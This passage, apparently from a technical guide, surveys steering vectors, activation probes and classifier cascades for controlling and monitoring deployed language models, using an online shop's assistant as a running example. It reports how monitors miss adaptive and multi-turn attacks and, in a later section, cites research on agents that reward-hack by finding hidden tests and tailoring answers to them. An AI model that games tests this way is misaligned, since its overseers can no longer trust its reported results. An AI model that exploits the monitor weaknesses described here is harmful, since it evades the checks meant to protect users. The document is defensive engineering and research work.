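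In the control experiments, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages on which each neuron fires most, its automatic description, and the words its output makes more likely. They trained nothing and used no labelled examples. The chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the evidence for using neurons to steer is stronger than the evidence for using them to decide when to steer.

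This result is better than what autoencoder features achieved on AxBench, perhaps partly because of how the features were selected. AxBench relied on descriptions of what activates a feature. An engineer who wants to change the output should care more about what a direction adds, which she can find in the weights for a neuron. But in their rebuttal to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen found that their check on a feature's influence over the output improved steering only modestly, which complicates this explanation.

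Describing neurons takes fewer resources than training an autoencoder. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 in total, and fine-tuned a model of the same size to write them. Large models may be harder to search. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. When more neurons contribute to each token, each one may account for less of any behaviour, though these results don't measure steering directly.

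The alternative to reading descriptions is to try everything. The *Neuron Persona Library* records what happened when its creators pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" They set the push by

c = ± α · r / ‖w‖

where r is the typical magnitude of the residual stream at that layer. With α = 1, the added vector is as large as everything the model had computed up to that point. They began at 1.25 and tried weaker pushes whenever the reply was incoherent, which brought the total to almost 1.9 million replies. In 3.9% of the final replies the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

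Even a search on that scale covers only one question, and its results aren't perfectly stable. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the only difference was which other requests the processor handled at the same time. The clear cases were more stable, with 536 of 580 personas appearing in all three arrangements tested. An operator that steers strongly could therefore see replies change with server load, which is another reason a weaker push is safer.

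### Vectors from a few words

The words that a neuron's output makes more likely come from a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer it estimates how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final layer, at the same token and later ones. *jspace-lenses*, a public set for two open models, gives the formula as an average of derivatives over positions and prompts:

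J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the most probable words suggest what the model is about to express. Fitting a lens takes only unlabelled text, in this case 1,000 prompts, and produces one matrix per layer. *Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters* cautions that a lens works only with the exact model it was fitted to, so an operator who fine-tunes her model should fit a new lens.

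An engineer can also use the lens in reverse to find a vector that raises a chosen word's score. Let u be the vector that the model compares with its final activations to score the word "sincerely". Ignoring a rescaling step before the scores, adding v at an earlier layer changes that score by about u · Jv. For a given length of v, the change is largest when v points along Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Averaging the Jᵀu vectors for a handful of formal words would give a candidate vector for formal tone without any example replies.

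Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tested the idea in September 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on his laptop. He compared his vectors with one for writing in capitals that other researchers had extracted from a specially fine-tuned copy of the model. Vectors built from concept words worked very well for simple styles, such as capitals or an odd manner of speaking, but for complex behaviours that a few words can't represent, they were brittle and tended to make the model hallucinate. This is one person's experiment on one small model, but the limit he found is what we would expect from the formula, since the vector is designed only to make certain words more likely.

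A vector built from the words "sincerely" and "kindly" might make the assistant more formal, or it might just add those two words to casual replies. This method looks hopeless for refund promises, because promises and refusals use nearly the same words.

A better lens may help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add mostly noise to the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into groups, fits a separate matrix to each and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but better reading does not necessarily lead to better steering. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected vectors to fail at steering wherever a simpler lens could find no trace of the task. In tests on six models with 4,032 combinations of prompt formats, the two failures did not go together,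 so an engineer who discards every vector with an unhelpful list of words may discard some that work.

Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* also finds controls without using words. The method looks for the directions at one layer that cause the largest changes at a later one, which takes only about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. These directions come without labels, so someone then has to steer with each one and read the replies to work out what it does.

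### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network that produces numbers for another network to use. Here it is a function H that turns an engineer's typed description s into a steering vector. Training adjusts H to reduce the same loss as for a single learned vector, with H(s) in place of that vector, summed over many descriptions that each have their own example replies. The corrections pass back through the frozen language model into H, which has to serve all the behaviours at once. If H is trained on enough behaviours, it can produce a vector for a description that was not in its training data.

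HyperSteer (Sun et al., 2025) also takes in the activations of the model it steers. Sun and colleagues trained it on thousands of descriptions and reported that it beat other activation-steering methods, even on descriptions it had not seen in training.

The shop would need no examples, but only because the developer of the hypernetwork had already used many. A thousand descriptions with 72 replies each require 72,000 replies, which a language model usually has to write. Producing that many makes sense for a provider whose customers ask for thousands of different behaviours, but not for a shop that wants one formal tone and can write a hundred pairs in a day or two.

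A hypernetwork is also limited by its training data. In AxBench, every task is to bring a concept into the reply. A network trained only on such tasks has not been trained to keep a concept out, so from the shop's description "never promise a refund" it might produce a vector that makes the assistant talk about refunds more.

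## Use probes to decide when to act

Only about one in fifty requests to the shop's assistant involves refunds. A steering vector or an output check aimed at refunds would still act on the other 980,000 requests a day, where it can only add cost or do harm. A probe can identify the conversations that need the stronger control, so that the software applies it only to them.

### Training a probe

The simplest probe is linear. For each token it computes

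p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the residual stream at one layer, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property in question. To find w and b, an engineer runs labelled texts through the model, records h and uses gradient descent to reduce

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others. The model's own weights don't change.

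Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers, and that the first rises when a customer wants her money back and the second rises with the length of her message. Training might produce w = (2, 0) and b = −6. A token at (5, 1) then gets p = σ(4), or about 0.98, and a token at (2, 3) gets p = σ(−2), or about 0.12. The software raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. If the refund requests in the training examples were longer than the other messages, training would give length some weight, and the probe would flag long complaints about late parcels. The shop should therefore include long and angry messages on other subjects among its harmless examples.

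A trained probe usually detects harmful text better than neurons chosen without labels do. However, staff cannot tell from its thousands of weights why an alarm was raised, so *GateWatch* (2026) replaces the weights with logical rules.

### Little computing, but access to the activations

A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute h anyway to write its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

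The software still has to get the activations out of the serving engine. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, but it ran on a dedicated GPU.

An operator who rents a model usually can't see its activations, but she can run a small open model on the same text and probe that instead. The Japanese company Rakuten does this to find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, probing an 8-billion-parameter Llama gave an F1 score of 96%, while prompting the same Llama gave 51%. Goodfire says GPT-5 Mini would cost 10 times as much as the probe, and Claude Opus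 4.1 500 times as much, for similar accuracy. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but it also reports that a much smaller language model it fine-tuned for the task matched the best probe on one measure and beat it on another. Probes become more attractive when the operator wants many detectors, because they can all use the same pass through the small model.

The model itself can also detect misuse with little extra computation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic appends a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. With prefix caching, the server only has to process the instruction and a few tokens of output. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority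 ones. An operator who rents a model could do the same with one extra request per reply, if the provider's cache covers the conversation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) combines this method with probes. The software adds an instruction to a temporary copy of the conversation, and a probe reads the activations there. Earlier work found that such instructions help probes on unfamiliar kinds of text.

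### Short signals in long texts

A probe gives one score per token, but the operator needs one verdict per conversation. The obvious solution is to average over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · hⱼ

Suppose a probe scores each token of a harmful 20-token sentence at 5 and every other token at −1, and the software raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. The sentence triggers the alarm in a 40-token message, where the average is 2, but not in a 10,000-token document, where the average is −0.99.

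Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 5 in both cases, but it also means any single harmless token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above 0 by accident, a 200-token message causes a false alarm 0.2% of the time, and a million-token prompt almost always does.

Both problems appeared in a production model when Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the tests included harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows some of the detectors they compared. An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and learns which tokens should count most.

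| Detector | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Probe trained and run with maximum scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.1% |
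| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The weighted error in the last column covers all nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is why the probe that uses maximum scores does so badly. The two linear probes use the same kind of training and differ only in how they combine the scores, yet one misses nearly every long attack and the other hardly any.

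Kramár and colleagues chose the attention probe that takes the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens. It performs almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Combining scores this way solved the problem of length, but the probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. They conclude that a probe also needs varied training data to work across the different kinds of traffic a deployed model receives.

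Both probes and language models missed many adaptive attacks, in which an attacker adjusts the request to get past the safeguards. On one set of these attacks, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

Labels cause a related difficulty. They normally apply to a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge each token as it arrives. Two conversations may open with the same polite question about an order, and only one may end in a refund promise. If training demands the right label at every token, it pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Cunningham and colleagues multiply each token's loss by

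exp(zₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score at token t before σ, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ sets how strongly the weight favours high scores. The innocent opening has a low score and so hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, by contrast, any high score gets a large weight, and training pushes it down. Alfano and colleagues went further and had a language model divide each conversation into single requests, actions and explanations and label every piece.

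### Examples written by a model

Operators often have few real examples of the behaviour they want to catch, or can't use them for privacy reasons. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, using only synthetic examples. The probes also worked on real conversations from other sources, about as well as medium-sized language models did.

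Rakuten could not let Goodfire train on customers' personal data, so Goodfire trained these probes on synthetic messages too. Probes that read sparse-autoencoder features kept much more of their accuracy on real messages than probes that read raw activations. Most earlier studies had found no such advantage. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including the large amount of Japanese text. On English text alone, its autoencoder probes did no better than the raw-activation probes.

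The shop could have a language model write a few thousand refund conversations in an afternoon. The shop should still label several hundred real conversations by hand and keep them for testing, because a test on synthetic messages can't show that real customers write differently.

### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Suppose 100 of one million exchanges are harmful. A probe detects 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and 49,995 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 530 is correct. Despite its 95% detection rate, the probe raises too many false alarms to be useful for blocking.

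In a cascade, the probe's alarms go to a costlier check, such as a language model with a detailed prompt. Say that this check detects 95% of bad exchanges and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the two make their errors independently, the cascade catches

100 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90

bad exchanges and raises

999,900 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 500

false alarms.

| Set-up | Bad exchanges caught | False alarms | Exchanges the costly check reads |
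|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0 |
| Check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Probe, then check | 90 | 500 | 50,090 |

Compared with running the check on everything, the cascade catches about five fewer true cases, raises about 9,500 fewer false alarms and runs the check a twentieth as often. Even so, only 15% of its alarms are correct.

The figure of 500 false alarms depends heavily on the two stages making independent errors. If the probe also flags every harmless exchange that the check flags, the cascade raises 9,999 false alarms, as many as the check alone. Overlap affects the number of catches much less. The cascade catches 95 exchanges if both stages miss the same five, and 90 if they miss different ones. An operator should therefore measure the cascade's false-alarm rate on real traffic instead of multiplying the rates of its parts. She can also lower the probe's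 threshold, since an alarm at the first stage only triggers one more check.

### The cascades for Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds. The software uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash did alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The cost was lower than Flash's 8% share of cases would suggest, presumably because most of the prompts sent to Flash were short.

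A cascade can outperform Flash alone because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash sometimes misjudges a prompt on which the probe is confidently right, and the cascade never sends that prompt to Flash. Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse. The margin over Flash is uncertain, however. Most of the settings have overlapping error bars, and Kramár and colleagues drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They also write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models on its own, but their results table puts both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead of every probe. The main argument for the cascade is its lower cost, where the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

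Anthropic's cascade guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations while the model writes and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a small Claude model. The final score combines both:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score in the formula because a probe and a text classifier share fewer errors than two text classifiers do. In their tests, combining a probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the second classifier used far more compute than the probe.

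Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first version. The paper puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

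The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the probe contributed. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design with newer parts, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final design's 0.05%. The probe's clear benefit is that it cut the cost to an eighth of that of the best design without one.

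The system also resisted attacks better when Anthropic paid people to try to break it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it shows that determined attackers can still get through.

An operator can estimate the overhead by multiplying the share of traffic the probe escalates by the cost of the check relative to the main model's. Anthropic's check is much smaller than Opus, but if the shop's check costs as much per exchange as its assistant, escalating 5.5% of traffic adds about 5.5% to the bill.

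### Block, escalate or steer

The software can respond to an alarm by blocking the reply, passing the case to a better check or a person, or switching on another control for that conversation only. Blocking suits detectors with very few false alarms. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, the shop would refuse 500 requests a day.

The timing of an alarm limits what each response to it can achieve. A probe that reads the customer's message can act before the model writes anything, while a probe that reads the reply may not raise the alarm until the customer has seen half of it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that lets a probe run either in line with the model or alongside it. An in-line probe can stop a request before the next token. A probe running alongside adds no delay, but its alarm may come too late to stop that reply. For in-line probes, the engineer also has to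 decide whether the software lets the reply through or stops it when the probe fails to return a result in time. The shop would let the reply through if the failed probe checks tone, and stop it if the probe checks refunds.

Steering only after an alarm changes the usual formula to

h′ = h + gαv

where g is 1 if the probe's score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The gated vectors of Heyman and Vandeputte make a similar decision at every token, but here a separate detector makes it, and the engineer can test and replace the detector without touching the vector.

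Suppose a vector that makes replies about refunds more careful also garbles 2% of the replies it acts on. Applied to all traffic, it would garble 20,000 replies a day. If the vector is applied only when a probe flags a refund request, and the probe detects 95% of those requests with a 5% false-alarm rate, the vector acts on 68,000 conversations a day and garbles 1,360 replies. However, the probe's misses add to the vector's own failures. If the vector works on 90% of inputs, only 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of refund requests get the intended effect.

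The probe should read an earlier layer than the one where the software adds the vector. Otherwise the vector changes the activations that determine whether it stays on, and the control may switch on and off repeatedly within a reply.

There is little published evidence on this combination. Alfano and colleagues want the system to be able to steer the model towards a safe response after an alarm, and they want the score to drop once the model refuses so that the user can see the refusal. Their probe reduced the estimated success rate of one set of attacks on Beam from 8.27% to 0.56%. But that figure counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, so it measures detection and doesn't show whether steering would have made the response safe.

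For the shop, escalation is the better use of a probe. About 400 refund requests a day still get the wrong label, so they receive a freely written reply instead of the fixed message. A probe could check every message not labelled as a refund request. At the error rates in the cascade example, the probe and a more expensive check together would find about 361 of the 400 and send them to staff, along with about 490 messages unrelated to refunds.

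That leaves 39 freely written replies to refund requests. If the model makes promises and the output check misses them at the same rates as before, one promise gets through about every 26 days instead of every two and a half. Promises probably get through more often than that, because here too the errors are unlikely to be independent. The shop also has to keep the probe up to date, since a probe fits only the exact version of the model whose activations it was trained on (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026).

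### What activations add to the text

A probe is worth using only if it costs less than a monitor that reads the text, or catches things that such a monitor misses. Lower cost is the stronger argument, as the evidence that probes catch more is mixed. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. However, the probe was trained on more than a million passages labelled by the same procedure that produced the test, so it could have learned exactly how that procedure separates harmful from harmless passages. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a fairer design, comparing a monitor of the visible text, a probe, and the two together within each setting. An operator with a few hundred labelled conversations can run the same comparison.

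The argument for using activations is strongest where a model's text may hide what it is doing, as in reward hacking. An agent asked to write a working program may instead find the hidden tests and tailor its answer to them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models and three benchmarks. Goodfire found a direction associated with cheating by taking a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples, and says its probes catch cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning miss. These figures too come from a vendor and concern a product it sells. Goodfire proposes pausing a run when the probe raises an alarm, or repairing the faulty task that led to the cheating.

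Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic expects to need more monitoring of this kind because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves text monitors with less to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

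## Compare effect and side effects before choosing

A steering vector that makes replies much more formal is no use to the shop if it also garbles one reply in five. Most controls on activations have an adjustable strength, and both the effect and the damage vary with it. In November 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that steering often degrades a model badly, and that many papers ignored the damage or used measures that understated it. Several later benchmarks measure effect and damage together.

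### Plot effect against damage

To compare controls fairly, the operator runs each one on the same requests at several strengths and records its effect and damage at each. Suppose the shop gets the invented results below. A reply counts as spoiled if it is garbled or doesn't answer the customer.

| Setting | Rise in formality (points) | Spoiled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Vector A, strength 1 | 1.2 | 1% |
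| Vector A, strength 2 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Vector A, strength 3 | 3.0 | 20% |
| Vector B, strength 1 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| Vector B, strength 2 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Vector B, strength 3 | 2.0 | 3% |

Vector A has the best score, but at that setting it would spoil 200,000 replies a day. If the shop accepts at most 1% spoiled replies, vector A raises formality by only 1.2 points and vector B by 1.8. The prompt raises formality more than vector A does at strength 1 and spoils fewer replies, so engineers say it dominates that setting. The shop can discard a dominated setting whatever its priorities are. Neither the prompt nor vector B at strength 2 dominates the other, so the shop has to decide whether another 0.3 points of formality are worth 5,000 more spoiled replies a day.

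The operating point is the setting that the operator fixes before deployment. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) picks the strength with the largest effect among those that keep fluency and adherence to the request both above 85 out of 100. The choice of minimum score can change which method looks best. In a test on emotions, raising the minimum from 75 to 90 cut the measured gain of contrastive activation addition by 94 percentage points but did not reduce the gain of another method, SEA. The operator should therefore set the minimum before seeing the results.

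She should also distrust a setting that scores much higher than its neighbours. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a swing of 10 percentage points between neighbouring strengths as noise. A setting whose neighbours also do well is a safer choice, and she should measure its final score on requests she didn't use to choose it. The first sweep can be small. *PIVOT* (2026) steered a tutoring model towards particular teaching moves and found the same pattern on a reduced test set as on the larger one. The effect peaked at moderate strengths, and relevance and fluency fell sharply at high ones.

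### SteerScope tests 23 methods in the same way

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including many forms of activation steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The study uses the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and 500 target concepts, but it tests full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because it is resource-intensive.

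SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the effect by having GPT-4o-mini rate, from 0 to 2, how clearly a reply expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias (two metrics), resistance to harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. The other three measure retention in other languages and dependence on the number and choice of training examples.

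For each damage metric j, Yang and colleagues compute

dⱼ = (score without the control − score with it) / range of the metric

and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. Composite damage is the plain average:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A value of 0.10 means that the model lost, on average, a tenth of each metric's range.

On both models, any activation method that had a larger effect than prompting also did more damage. The strongest activation method was A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's gated vectors that acts at every layer. At the steering strength with the best overall score, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that learn from examples by gradient descent generally did less damage for the same effect than methods that don't use gradient descent, such as difference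 of means.

The table shows part of the trade-off for the larger model, measured in a separate test on 50 concepts in English. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Control | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
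| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A language model wrote the tailored prompts. The blunt prompt is a fixed sentence that tells the model to bring in the concept even if it makes no sense. It had about as much effect as A-PSR but reduced relevance two and a half times as much. Prompts can therefore have large side effects too, and steering may be the better choice for an operator who needs a very strong effect. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that steering's adjustable strength allows settings that a carefully written prompt doesn't reach.

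Weighting all eleven kinds of damage equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. The tailored prompt remained undominated in 99.8% of them on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When they drew weights concentrated on a few kinds of damage, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. An operator who cares about only one or two kinds of damage could therefore find a method that suits her better than the prompt.

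The composite can also hide damage that matters. A value of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12 points on every metric, or 66 points on two metrics and none on the other nine. Gains can also offset losses. If a control makes the model refuse more of everything, a 20% drop in harmful requests answered can cancel out a 20% rise in harmless requests refused. The shop would notice the extra refusals at once, so it should look at each metric separately.

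Two features of the test limit how far the ranking applies to a shop. As in AxBench, the concepts come from a list of autoencoder features, and the task is always to work one into a reply, often where it doesn't belong. A formal tone fits almost any reply, so adding one should reduce relevance less. The ratings are also rough. In an earlier check of the same scoring method, the language-model judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but both correlations were under 0.6.

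Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths for most steering methods and chose the best one on the same requests that they used for scoring, whereas the prompts had only one setting each. This is another weakness of the study, but it makes the main finding more convincing, because steering did not outperform the prompts even with this advantage.

### Small training sets and other languages

SteerScope measures sample efficiency as the share of a method's full gain in overall score that the method achieves with fewer examples. The overall score combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, as in AxBench. On the larger model, difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their gains with only a few examples per concept, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more examples.

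A method can achieve a large share of a small gain and still have little effect. In a related test with 24 labelled replies per concept, A-PSR gained over four times as much as difference of means on the larger model. HyperSteer pools the examples for all the concepts, so its efficiency is also less impressive than it looks.

| Control | Gain from 24 replies, 2B model | Gain from 24 replies, 9B model | Retention, 2B model | Retention, 9B model |
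|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt (needs no examples) | 0.79 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The results also depend on which 24 replies the engineer picks. Yang and colleagues drew five different sets for each concept. On the smaller model, the gain from difference of means typically varied by 0.04 between sets, which is more than its average gain of 0.03. A-PSR's gain varied by 0.12 around an average of 0.63. LoRA's poor result on the larger model may be partly due to its training settings, since its learning rate was more than five times as high as on the smaller model.

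The retention columns compare the average gain on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with the gain in English. Difference of means scored 0.46 because its side effects were worse in the other languages. The vector raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and elsewhere, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. If the shop tested only whether its Spanish replies were formal, it would miss these larger losses.

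### Broad traits and exact wording

How well steering compares with prompting also depends on how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this with SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to sound enthusiastic. The next level specifies how, such as through celebratory emphasis, and the most specific level requires exact wording, such as "hooray". Each combination of subject and level has eight targets, and each target has 70 training questions and 30 test questions.

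One study compared prompts, difference of means and other vectors on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using five further questions per target to choose each vector's strength. GPT-4.1 mini rated the replies from 0 to 4 on meeting the target, following the request and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. On Gemma 2 9B, the study reports that the score for difference of means fell from 2.76 on broad targets to 0.07 on exact wording, while the score for prompting stayed near 3. Averaging the subjects in the study's main results table gives slightly different figures but the same pattern.

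| Control, Gemma 2 9B | Broad target | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Difference of means matches the prompt on broad targets and is fairly close on manner. It fails only on exact wording, where it does no better than no control. One likely reason is that enthusiasm affects most of the words in a reply, while "hooray" is one word in a hundred and barely changes the average activations. Preference training helps because it penalises the vector when the word is missing.

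Whether steering beats prompting on broad targets depends on how good the prompt is. On Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt with three worked examples scored 3.33 on broad targets, while steering with difference of means scored 2.68. A few examples gave most of the benefit for broad targets and manner, but extra examples helped less with exact wording and sometimes made results worse.

A formal tone is a broad target, so a vector has a fair chance of working as well as a prompt for the shop. If the house style also requires every reply to open with "Dear customer", the shop should put that in the prompt or have its software add it. The engineer should build the vector from replies to real customer messages. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that elicit a style, and found that the traits they produced became significantly weaker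 when the model wrote emails or summaries.

The refund rule is a specific target, because a promise and a referral to staff can differ by only a few words. SteerEval tests whether a control can add something to a reply, so it is only indirect evidence of whether one can keep something out. Still, a vector that barely captures the difference is unlikely to prevent promises reliably, and increasing its strength would not fix that. In SteerEval's worked cases, the score for exact wording often stayed low even at strengths that damaged the rest of the reply.

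### Combine a prompt with a weak vector

A steering vector and a prompt can work together, and the best evidence comes from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity with difference-of-means vectors, each built from 100 contrasting samples, at strengths from −5 to 5.

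Combining a prompt with a steering vector had a stronger effect than using either alone. On Gemma 3 12B, adding a vector at strength 0.5 to a prompt moved sentiment by about half a point on a scale from −1 to 1, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. Braun and colleagues judge that the combination offers the best balance of effect and quality at moderate strengths. At strengths above 1, however, it could damage summaries more than the vector alone did.

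At strengths above 2, the model invented facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at still higher strengths it repeated the same words. Sentiment vectors caused far more invention than readability vectors, which is a reason for the shop to steer towards formality rather than warmth or cheer. An assistant steered to sound positive might falsely tell a customer that her parcel arrives tomorrow or that her refund has gone through.

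Steering's advantage over prompting was clearest on small models. On Llama 3.2 1B, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism and 0.79 with a steering vector at strength 2. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong, and prompting had almost no effect on quality. Both methods improved with model size, but prompting improved more. If that trend continues, a vector is even less necessary on the large hosted models that most operators rent, though neither this study nor SteerScope tested those models.

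Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the vector to tokens whose activations were already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the effect, so it may be little better than steering at a lower strength.

### Steer only the start of the reply

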